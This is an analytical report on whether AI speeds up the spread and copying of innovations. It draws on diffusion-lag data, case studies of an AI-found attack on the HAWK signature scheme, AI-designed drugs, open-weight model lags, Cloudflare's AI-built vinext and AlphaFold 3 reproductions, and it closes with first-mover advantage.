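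Selection can also exaggerate the trend. Suppose two technologies date from 2005, and one takes five years to reach the average country while the other takes 40. Data ending in 2023 can include only the first, so the average lag is five years. Data ending in 2050 can include both, which raises the average to 22.5 years. This problem mostly affects recent decades, so it can't explain why passenger aviation, invented in 1903, had an average lag of 28 years when steamships had taken 119.

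The lags are also uncertain because the invention dates mark different stages of development. The date used is that of a patent for steamships, a laboratory cell for solar power and a prototype for electric cars, but a commercial launch for each generation of mobile network. If engineers had a working version of 4G five years before its launch in Norway, counting from that version, as is done for solar power, would make the lag seven years instead of two. The choice of starting date also affects the lag for AI-enabled discoveries. The planned approval of rentosertib in 2030 would come 11 years after Insilico's software picked the target, but less than ten years after the company chose the molecule.

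Country averages are also a poor measure of rivalry between leading firms. A technology counts as having arrived in a country as soon as anyone there uses it, whether one monopolist or 50 competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so data of this kind would not show one of them leading the others, even by several years. An average lag of 41 years is therefore compatible with outside developers copying TurboQuant in two days. Similarly, shorter lags between countries don't prove that firms' head starts are eroding. Proving that requires data on when competitors entered a market.

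The record is more relevant to Davidson's question of whether one country could outgrow the rest. Technologies now reach other countries within years instead of generations, which supports Davidson's view that spread would hold the leader back. But most owners of past technologies wanted to sell them abroad, so these averages don't cover a country that keeps its best AI at home.

### If the trend continues

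Comin and Hobijn wrote that the trend "cannot go on forever", and their version of it could not have continued past about 2002. They estimated an average lag of eight years for the internet, which they date from 1983. If the lag shrank by 4.3 years per decade from there, it would reach zero for inventions of about 2002.

Fink and colleagues' percentage version of the trend never reaches zero. The table extends two of their trend lines, one fitted to all 31 technologies and the other to only the three since 1990.

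| Year of invention | Typical lag, trend since 1779 | Typical lag, trend since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.9 years | 15 months |
| 2036 | 7.0 years | 8 months |

The second line depends on 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive versions of one technology, so it is a poor basis for forecasting how other technologies will spread. If the longer trend continues, a discovery made in 2026 would typically reach a country in about 2034. Some technologies would arrive much sooner and others, particularly those that need new infrastructure, much later.

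The longer trend gives a typical lag of about 8.5 years for an invention of 2019. Rentosertib, AI's best-known drug, would be slower, taking 11 years to reach even its first country. But one drug can't establish a pattern, and other medical advances in the data were slow too, with average lags of 14 years for kidney transplants and 19 for liver transplants.

If AI only sped up discovery, all of these lags would stay the same, because they are measured from the date of invention. AI-enabled technologies would break from the trend only if they spread faster than others of the same kind and age. An algorithm that reached a hundred countries in a week would not be evidence of this, since software could already spread that fast. A new type of battery or a drug in regular use in most countries within three years of its discovery would be far more surprising, and a dozen such cases would be hard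 to explain as luck.

To test convincingly whether AI-enabled discoveries spread faster than others, researchers would list them as they were announced, so that later failures stayed in the sample. They would pair each one with a similar discovery made without AI, time both from the same kind of event, and record when each country first used each discovery and how much that country was using it five and ten years later. Without the later figures on use, they could mistake a rush of trials for wide use. If new technologies reached poorer countries sooner but those countries still used them only a third as much as rich ones did, most people there would still be waiting for the benefits.

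## Which steps AI has shortened so far

Most AI-enabled discoveries are too recent to show how long they take to spread between countries, but several have dates for the earlier steps, from the search for a result to its first use. AI has saved the most time on steps that researchers can do entirely on a computer, and little so far on steps that require recruiting patients or making a material.

### An attack on HAWK

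Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. A large quantum computer could break most current signature methods, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new ones that would withstand it. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the designs still in contention in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation. One was HAWK, developed by a team that included Dutch researchers.

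Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK that is much faster than any previously known. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as unworkable before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

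The 60 hours exclude earlier human work. HAWK disguises a regular grid of points, called a lattice, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the size of this problem, and the model found such a symmetry. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, possibly helped by knowing that an attack existed.

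Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July 2026. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had longer than 17 hours to check the result, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June, roughly four to eight weeks before they withdrew HAWK.

The attack weakened HAWK without making it easy to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that breaking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions that NIST was considering, would now take an estimated 2¹⁰⁸ operations instead of 2¹⁵⁰. A billion processors, each performing a billion operations a second, would still need about ten million years. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the scheme's parameters, but HAWK would then have been too inefficient to compete.

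The result could take effect at once because acting on it only meant stopping something. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no company had to replace it, and eight other candidates remained. The designers could make the decision themselves. Negative results can take effect just as quickly in other fields. A company can end a drug trial the day it learns the drug is harming patients, but it has to wait after a successful trial before it can sell the drug. If browsers and bank cards had already relied on HAWK, replacing it could have taken years, and criminals could have exploited a practical flaw immediately.

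Checking a result can take longer than finding it, even when all the work is digital. Mythos Preview also took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run the code against a small version of the scheme for about four hours on a large server and see whether it recovered a working key. Even the improved AES attack is far too slow to run in full, so the researchers had to check the reasoning and test the parts separately.

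*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes a similar distinction between fields. In mathematics and in searches for better programs, a computer can often check each candidate almost as soon as AI produces it, but in biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

### Software in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite a program many times and keeps the versions that score best. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to the servers in Google's data centres. Engineers could test the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads, before using it on real machines. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had been in use for more than a year, and the company said the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

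Here, Google used the algorithm widely before disclosing it. Google owned the servers, wrote the software that ran them and kept the savings, so it didn't have to persuade customers or wait for a regulator. A firm in that position can start using a new algorithm within days of a successful test. An algorithm that outsiders have to install takes longer. TurboQuant, for example, arrived in vLLM 22 days after Google announced it.

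AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. The change was small and Google's engineers could check it by computer, but in May 2025 it was still part of the design for a future chip. A circuit change is of no use until a factory makes the new chips and someone installs them.

### Drugs in late trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The table shows three of the most advanced of these drugs.

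| Drug and disease | What AI did | Stage in late 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Improved how tightly an antibody binds to its target and how long it lasts in the body | Phase 3 trials since January | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, for lung fibrosis | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 trial since September | Results in late 2029 |

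Zasocitinib is the closest to approval but has the weakest case for being called an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and aimed it at a target that researchers already knew. The company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

The reported savings are in the early work, such as Insilico Medicine's 18-month search for rentosertib's molecule. Later steps show no such gain. Zasocitinib will have taken between six and just over seven years to get from a compound to an FDA decision. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA's typical ranges are several months for Phase 1 (safety), up to two years for Phase 2 (signs that the drug works), and one to four years for Phase 3 (whether it works in many more people). The total is seven years at most, not counting the gaps between trials. On Insilico's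 schedule, rentosertib will need about nine years from its first human test to approval.

Treating patients takes up little of that time. The second-stage trial of rentosertib ended in August 2024, and the first patient in the third-stage trial took a dose 25 months later, in September 2026. The company then expects to spend 26 months recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres in China, or about one patient per centre every four months. The last patient will need a year of treatment. If the centres could recruit everyone in three months, the results would arrive almost two years sooner, with the same number of patients and length of treatment.

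GB-0895 has a similar schedule. Its maker, Generate Biomedicines, began two trials of 786 people each in January 2026 and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Recruitment would then take at least two years of a programme that should last about three. AI might help by searching medical records for suitable patients, but hospitals would still have to approach them, and the patients would have to agree.

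Approval takes less time than the trials. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA began a priority review of zasocitinib in September 2026, about six months before its decision is due. Takeda, which now owns the drug, tested it on nearly 3,000 patients before applying. Even an instant review would have cut the time from compound to decision by less than a tenth.

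AI could also help by choosing molecules that fail less often. About 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% of those get through Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those that do get through Phase 3, so 6 or 7% pass all three. If better molecules doubled the success rate in Phase 2 alone, companies would need about half as many candidates for each drug that passed every phase, though each successful drug would take as long as before. It is too early to tell whether molecules chosen by AI fail less often. At least two earlier AI candidates have failed, one in Phase 1 and one in Phase 2.

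### Crystals that someone still has to make

In materials science, AI has predicted far more new materials than laboratories have made. Kohli (2026), in an essay on research at Google DeepMind, presents the company's GNoME program as a way to find new stable materials. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and researchers working independently of it had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Because the researchers worked independently, their results are good evidence that some predictions were right, but they don't show how fast laboratories can make the predicted structures.

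Chemists who identify a stable crystal still need a recipe for making it, a test of whether it is useful, and a way to produce it in quantity. A battery maker would then need to build cells from the material and charge and discharge them repeatedly to see how soon they wear out. AI can propose recipes and predict some properties, but heating the ingredients in an oven and testing the batteries still take as long as before.

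Robots can make and test far more samples than people can. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a laboratory at Northwestern University where AI will design proteins and machines will make and test them. The US National Science Foundation is paying $20 million towards it, and the plan is to produce and study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. At that rate, a similar laboratory for crystals would need about 29 years to get through GNoME's list. It could finish much sooner if it tested only the thousand crystals that AI picked as most promising.

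Automation does not yet reach the slowest experiments. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory near San Francisco, according to a Reuters report cited by Sina. This suggests that at least one AI company considers experiments a constraint worth spending money on.

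### More ideas than laboratories can test

These cases might be unusual, but working scientists also reported saving time in a survey. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

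About 44% also said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. According to Sina, the most common main constraint was physical experiments and data collection, named by 24% of all the scientists and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

Part of the time saved goes on checking what AI produces. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of them on checking gains a little over five. Sina reports that about a fifth of the saved time goes into experiments and data collection. That would add about 1.4 hours a week to the nearly eight that researchers in many fields already spend on such work, an increase of less than a fifth. If AI multiplies the number of ideas, an increase that small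 won't keep up.

Most of the time saved probably comes from desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. They found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. More specialised systems can save more time. Blekhman describes two, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin produced a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but the treatment still has to go through the same trials as any other.

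AI can speed up discovery even while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose, to use Sina's example, that a research group used to have ten good ideas a month and could test eight. With AI it has 100 ideas and can test ten. The backlog now grows by 90 a month instead of two, but the group tests 25% more ideas. It could gain much more by choosing better ideas to test. If one idea in ten is right, testing ten at random will find one correct idea a month on average. If AI can rank the ideas so that half of the top ten are right, testing those ten will find five.

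Nobody knows how good that ranking is. Interviewed by Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu expects AI to help laboratories choose which hypotheses to test, but says the study did not specifically examine the quality of the untested ones. Codreanu also notes that computational fields can both propose and test hypotheses entirely on a computer. Backlogs should shrink most often in those fields.

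The survey has weaknesses. Hall points out that it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The scientists estimated their own savings. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost funding or staff. About half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If scientists shift to questions that are easy to check, the average time from idea to result will fall even if no question gets easier to answer.

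### What faster trials would have to show

AI has clearly shortened reading, design and programming, as well as testing when the test is a program. Nothing yet shows that it has shortened clinical trials, chip manufacturing or the testing of new materials.

Rentosertib's schedule shows roughly how much would have to change for drugs to reach patients much sooner. Removing the 25-month gap before the last trial and cutting that trial's recruitment to three months would shorten the time from candidate to approval from nine years and seven months to about five years and seven months. Reaching three years would also require running trials at the same time or approving drugs after shorter trials. Faster review alone couldn't save that much time, because review is a small part of the total.

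Even if drugs start reaching patients in three years, AI might not be the cause. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 40,000 volunteers for their Covid-19 vaccine trial in about four months, and regulators authorised the vaccine before the end of the year. Governments and companies achieved this speed by treating the pandemic as an emergency.

Two comparisons would help to identify AI's effect. The first is between AI-designed drugs and ordinary drugs for the same disease that entered trials in the same year. If the AI-designed drugs reached a decision in half the time across several diseases, under the same safety rules, the most likely reason would be better molecules. The second is between trials that used AI to find patients and plan visits and trials that did not, because such tools could speed up the testing of any drug. Evidence could start to appear years before any approvals,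 since trial registries list each study's start date and expected results date.

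## How long it takes rivals to copy an innovation

An innovator's rivals can use the same AI tools for reading, design and programming, so whether head starts are shrinking depends on how long copying takes. Economists measured versions of this lag long before AI could help with such work. Their results range from about a year to 33 years, mainly because they timed different things.

### The evidence from before AI

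In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms about how soon competitors learned what the firms were working on. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) reports his finding that news of a firm's development work reached competitors within 12 to 18 months. Once the product existed, competitors had the technical details within about another year. Both figures measure how long rivals take to learn about an innovation, and a rival who knows how a product works may still need years to make one.

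Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner had already studied that later stage, using figures from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the legal imitation of 48 new products. As Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation*, imitators on average spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The costs covered everything from research to building a factory and starting to market the product. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research until it began selling, so it left out any wait before the research began. They also found that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years of launch, which is closer to a measure of copying lag.

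Adams and colleagues used citations instead. Their data cover 2.4 million papers from 110 American universities and 230,000 from 200 large firms, published between 1981 and 1999. They assume that the chance of one paper citing another L years after its publication is

chance of citation = α × e^(−β₁L) × (1 − e^(−β₂L))

where α sets the general level. The last factor rises as news of the paper spreads, and the middle one falls as the paper goes out of date. With the values they found, citations peak after about 1/β₁ years. When one firm's scientists cited another's, the peak came after 3.3 years. For patents from the same firms it came after 4.8 years. The mean lag is about twice as long as the peak, because some papers go on collecting citations for decades. Science also took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries, such as metals and machinery, as the fastest, such as drugs and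 electrical equipment.

Much of the 3.3 years is the time it takes to do and publish the next piece of work. Scientists know their own firm's results before publication, yet the peak lag in citing them is still 1.8 years. The lag for a rival's results is about a year and a half longer. Citations are also weak evidence of copying, because scientists sometimes cite a paper to refute it, and patent examiners and lawyers often choose the citations in a patent.

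Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long after a product's commercial launch competitors began to enter the market. Across 46 major products, the average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the drop mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and partly to market growth. Market growth can bring rivals in sooner without making them any better at copying, since a firm that could have copied a product in 1900 might have waited until enough people wanted one.

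| Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firm decides to develop a product | Rivals know of the project | 12 to 18 months |
| Firm has developed the product | Rivals know how it works | About 12 months |
| Imitator begins research | Imitator begins selling | 70% of the innovator's time |
| Firm publishes a paper or patent | Another firm's paper or patent cites it | Most often 3.3 years (papers) or 4.8 years (patents) |
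| Product goes on sale | Competitors begin to enter | Almost 33 years, falling to 3.4 |

These figures can be combined in sequence, but averaging them would be meaningless because they have different starting points and some of the intervals contain others. Suppose an innovator needs five years to develop a product. A rival who hears of the project after 15 months, starts at once and needs 70% as long would finish three months before the innovator. A rival who waits for the launch, spends a year finding out how the product works and then takes three and a half years to imitate it would finish four and a half years after the launch.

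The two rivals work equally fast and differ only in when they start. Waiting is often sensible because new products can fail. In Boldrin and Levine's example, Indian drug makers waited about a year to see whether a drug sold. If AI halved the imitation work, the second rival would still be two years and nine months late.

Agarwal and Gort's figures also provide a baseline for judging AI's effect. The copying lag fell from 33 years to 3.4 in a little over 75 years, halving about every 23 years, while the adoption lag between countries has halved only about every 62 years. At the same rate, the copying lag would be about nine months for a product launched in 2026, without any help from AI. That is a long way to extrapolate from 46 products, but it suggests that a lag of a few months isn't in itself a sign that AI has changed anything.

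### Open-weight models

Researchers now track this lag most closely in AI itself. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the year so far.

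For the second estimate, Epoch calculated a lag for each day of the year. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

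This rule favors the follower. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Judged by scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap so much that Epoch's rule could treat the two as equal. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

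The gap in scores suggests the longer figure. Open models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gain takes about seven months.

The change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. Epoch calculated the October figure slightly differently, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varies widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

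The lag also depends on the skill being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on 70 short computer-security tasks and on simulated company networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch used different tests, so the two results don't show that the lag had widened again.

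AISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released no later than February 2026. In April, two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI declined to predict how soon open models would follow. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a lag of a few months, because the leading models can improve a lot in that time.

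Customers who can wait for a rival's model pay less. AISI compared costs on tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, both solved every time. It paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and estimated the cost of GLM-5.2 at $6.12.

### Unreleased models and distillation

All these measurements count from a model's release, but the company has the model earlier. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, though the company has been ahead for seven. If it holds back its next model for six months and rivals again need four months after the release, the measured lag stays the same while the real one grows to ten months. OpenAI's mathematical results of August 2026, which came from the unreleased Astra, show that a company can use a model productively before releasing it.

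Epoch acknowledges this problem. It also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Both problems make the measured lag too short.

Part of the measured lag reflects independent research rather than copying. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out on the same day, which left no time for either company to copy the other's. The companies had been making similar progress in parallel, and developers of open models also do a good deal of their own research.

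Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, is a more direct kind of copying. It can't begin until the follower has access to the leader's model, which normally means after release. By Epoch's estimate, training the follower's model might then take three months. If the total lag is four to six months, that leaves one to three months to collect the leader's answers, run experiments and prepare a release. A follower could meet that schedule more easily if its own model were nearly ready and it used the leader's answers only to improve it.

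Nobody has measured how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success: the company is very good at its work. Its line of models goes back to March 2021, further than almost any other in the industry. Both explanations could be true, since a skilled team would also get more out of a rival's answers.

Unreleased models could help separate the two, because rivals cannot distil a model that a laboratory keeps entirely to itself. If open models take about as long after completion to match an unreleased model as one on public sale, distillation probably matters little. If they take several months longer, it matters a great deal. This comparison would require completion dates, which laboratories rarely publish.

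### One week to rebuild Next.js

A rival must pay for expensive training to copy a language model, but not to copy ordinary software. Next.js is a free framework for building websites, made by Vercel, which earns money by hosting Next.js sites. Cloudflare, a competing host, wanted those sites to run easily on its own network. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, directed an AI model to write a replacement called vinext, which took less than a week and about $1,100 in AI fees.

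In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes building vinext, Cloudflare's version of Next.js. On the evening of the first day, 13 February, vinext could produce basic pages. On the third day, it could put working applications on Cloudflare's network. Faulkner spent the rest of the week on unusual cases and more tests, and by the end of it vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface, the set of functions that website developers call. Cloudflare had tried this before and failed, and Faulkner writes that such a project would normally take a team months or years.

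Faulkner doesn't think every project would go this way. Next.js has thorough documentation and thousands of public tests, and a free tool called Vite could already do the hardest technical work. The tests were especially useful because the AI could write a function, run tests taken from Next.js itself, read the errors and try again until everything passed. One commenter quoted by InfoQ found it paradoxical that developers who document their work well make it easier for someone else to clone.

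PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, objects that a fast rebuild copies only what people can see. Within days, Vercel's security team found seven flaws in vinext, two of them critical. The security firm Hacktron then found 24 with an automated scanner.

One of Hacktron's findings shows how a copy can pass its tests and still be dangerous. Websites often save a finished page and show it to the next visitor, which is faster than building it again. Next.js automatically does not do this when a request carries login details. Vercel had never documented this rule, which grew out of past incidents. The AI worked from the specification and left the rule out, so vinext could save the first logged-in user's private page and show it to everyone after them.

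Other critics doubted that anyone had read all the code in a week. In *The Pulse*, Gergely points out that Cloudflare boasted in its announcement of customers using vinext "in production" but revealed only much later that this meant a beta site. Gergely still considers the project a turning point because a result that mostly works would have been impossible a few months before.

How long the copying took depends on what counts as a working equivalent.

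| Stage | Time from the first code |
|---|---|
| Basic pages work | Same day |
| 94% of the interface | About a week |
| First beta version | About five months |
| Cloudflare recommends it for Next.js sites | Less than six months |

*Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* notes that some 20 weeks passed between the announcement and the first beta. The beta still could not build fixed pages in advance, and Next.js started faster from cold. By 1 August, Cloudflare's *Next.js* documentation was recommending vinext. Most of the time therefore went on finishing the copy. Five months is still fast for a job that several companies had failed to complete, but about 20 times as long as the headline figure.

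Vercel also had Next.js, which is about ten years old, to itself for most of a decade before anyone built a replacement this complete, so a week is the wrong number to compare with its head start. The time vinext takes to match each new Next.js feature would be a better measure of Vercel's future lead. Gergely expects Cloudflare to copy each change with AI, which might take days, but nobody has published those lags. Cloudflare took longer on a larger project, spending two months using AI agents to build EmDash, a successor to the publishing system WordPress, before launching a beta in April 2026.

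### Reproducing AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind described it in May 2024 but did not release the code until November, and then only for non-commercial use. According to MIT News, this led to a global race to build a version that companies could use.

| Model | Date | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
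|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | August 2024 | 3 |
| Chai-1 | October 2024 | 5 |
| Boltz-1 and Protenix | November 2024 | 6 |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | 17 |

These models differ in how openly they were released. HelixFold3 had the same ban on commercial use as the original, and Chai-1's developers released code for running the model but not for training it. A team at MIT released Boltz-1 with everything needed to retrain it. OpenFold3 took longest. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes it as a painstaking reconstruction by a large consortium. By September 2026, at least seven models of this type were available to download, according to a list in *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*.

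The true copying lag may be longer than six months, depending on what users needed. Drug companies mainly lacked permission to use AlphaFold 3, and in November 2024 Boltz-1 gave them an alternative they could use. Matching AlphaFold 3's accuracy has taken longer. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above Boltz at predicting protein structures, although the newer Boltz models have useful features that AlphaFold 3 lacks.

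Rivals copied AlphaFold 2 before AI could write much code. An academic near-copy came about seven months after AlphaFold 2's debut in late 2020. Close clones, OpenFold and UniFold, followed roughly a year after AlphaFold 2, according to *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022). The near-copy of AlphaFold 3 took six months and the careful reconstruction took 17 months, so copying was hardly any faster the second time.

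Conditions differed between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code, which helped the developers of its clones, but withheld AlphaFold 3's for six months. More teams also competed to copy AlphaFold 3. Still, better programming tools didn't obviously speed up the copying, perhaps because training and testing a scientific model takes time however quickly someone writes the code.

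Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's sister company, announced a more accurate system on 10 February, less than four months after OpenFold3 appeared. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, told Scientific American that the new system was "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

### Has copying sped up more than innovation?

Dividing the copying lag by the time between the leader's advances gives the number of generations that followers are behind. A shorter lag therefore brings followers closer to the leader only if it shrinks proportionally faster than the time between advances.

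AlphaFold 3 came about 41 months after AlphaFold 2, and the first near-copy of AlphaFold 2 took seven months, or 17% of that interval. Isomorphic's system came 21 months after AlphaFold 3, and Boltz-1, a near-copy of AlphaFold 3, took six months, or 29%. Followers copied slightly faster the second time, but their delay was a larger share of the time between generations. Two intervals can't establish a trend, and defining a generation differently could reverse the result.

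Epoch's index doesn't show followers gaining either. The average gap was about seven points in the October 2025 estimate and eight in the first five months of 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. AISI's tests do show followers catching up in cyber skills, but only with closed models that predate the jumps of April 2026.

The best evidence that AI has sped up copying more than inventing comes from software. Gergely estimates that AI made building vinext, a copy of Next.js, at least 100 times faster, while developers report average efficiency gains of only about 10% from AI. This comparison overstates the difference, because the vinext figure is a guess about a project unusually well suited to AI, and the 10% figure is an average over all kinds of work and is probably out of date now that models have improved. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because someone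 copying Next.js can check every attempt against the original, whereas someone inventing a new framework has to decide what it should do and whether anyone will want it.

Others can even copy an innovation before it reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that AI could turn published security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates.

AI has probably sped up copying more than innovation for software with good documentation and public tests. The evidence doesn't show this for AI models or for scientific programs such as AlphaFold, and there are no comparable figures yet for drugs, chips or materials.

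Researchers could better measure how long copying takes by following a fixed list of innovations from each year, chosen when their developers announced them. They would record when the innovator had a working version, when it released that version, when a rival first met the same standard, and when the innovator made its next advance. As with adoption lags between countries, leaving out innovations that nobody had copied yet would make the newest ones seem the easiest to copy.

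The other study would repeat Mansfield's comparison of imitation and innovation costs. If AI has made both cheaper in the same proportion, imitation should still cost near 65% as much as innovation for similar products. If Hatta is right about rewriting, the ratio should be much lower for software than for products that need a factory, and should fall with each new generation of models.

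## What being first is worth to a firm

A rival that rebuilds a product in a week still has to win customers for it, so how much a firm loses to quick copying depends on how much it gained by entering first. Economists and marketing researchers have argued about the advantage of entering first since the 1980s. Their data start at the first sale, and most of their evidence measures market share because profits are harder to find out.

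Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularised the term "first-mover advantage" in their 1988 research review, *First-Mover Advantages*. They argued that a pioneer could gain by learning from producing first, taking scarce assets before anyone else, and winning customers who would find it costly to switch. Followers could gain from the pioneer's spending, better knowledge of the market, changes in technology, and the pioneer's slowness to adapt. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming a mechanism that could produce it. AI affects these mechanisms in different ways.

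### How AI changes the balance

Firms usually make a product more cheaply as they gain experience. If each doubling of a firm's total output cuts its unit cost by 20%, a pioneer that has made 8,000 units when a follower has made 1,000 is three doublings ahead, and its unit cost is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the follower's. But Lieberman found that followers could enter 39 chemical industries late, despite steep learning curves, because production methods had spread. AI should weaken the pioneer's advantage where the lessons from experience are in documents or code, or where a simulation can reproduce them. It could strengthen the advantage where only the seller can see those lessons, as with data that a popular product collects from its users.

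A firm that moves first can take scarce assets, such as raw materials, good locations and a place in customers' minds. Lieberman (2010) judges in an encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage*, that taking them early "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". AI may make some of these assets matter more, because a follower that can copy a design still can't copy a grid connection or a delivery slot for advanced chips. Two companies testing drugs for the same rare disease also compete for the same patients, and the first to recruit can delay the second.

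Switching costs in software are likely to fall, because AI can do much of the work of moving data and rewriting connections to other programs when a customer changes supplier. Cloudflare's vinext already makes it easier for Next.js sites to change host. Retraining staff and regulatory checks will probably stay expensive for longer.

Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A firm that copies a messaging app still has to attract its own users. Research they cite found that network effects helped pioneers survive when rival products didn't work together but new versions of a product worked with old ones. If AI makes it cheap to write software that connects rival products, followers' customers could join the pioneer's network, and the pioneer would lose some of this protection.

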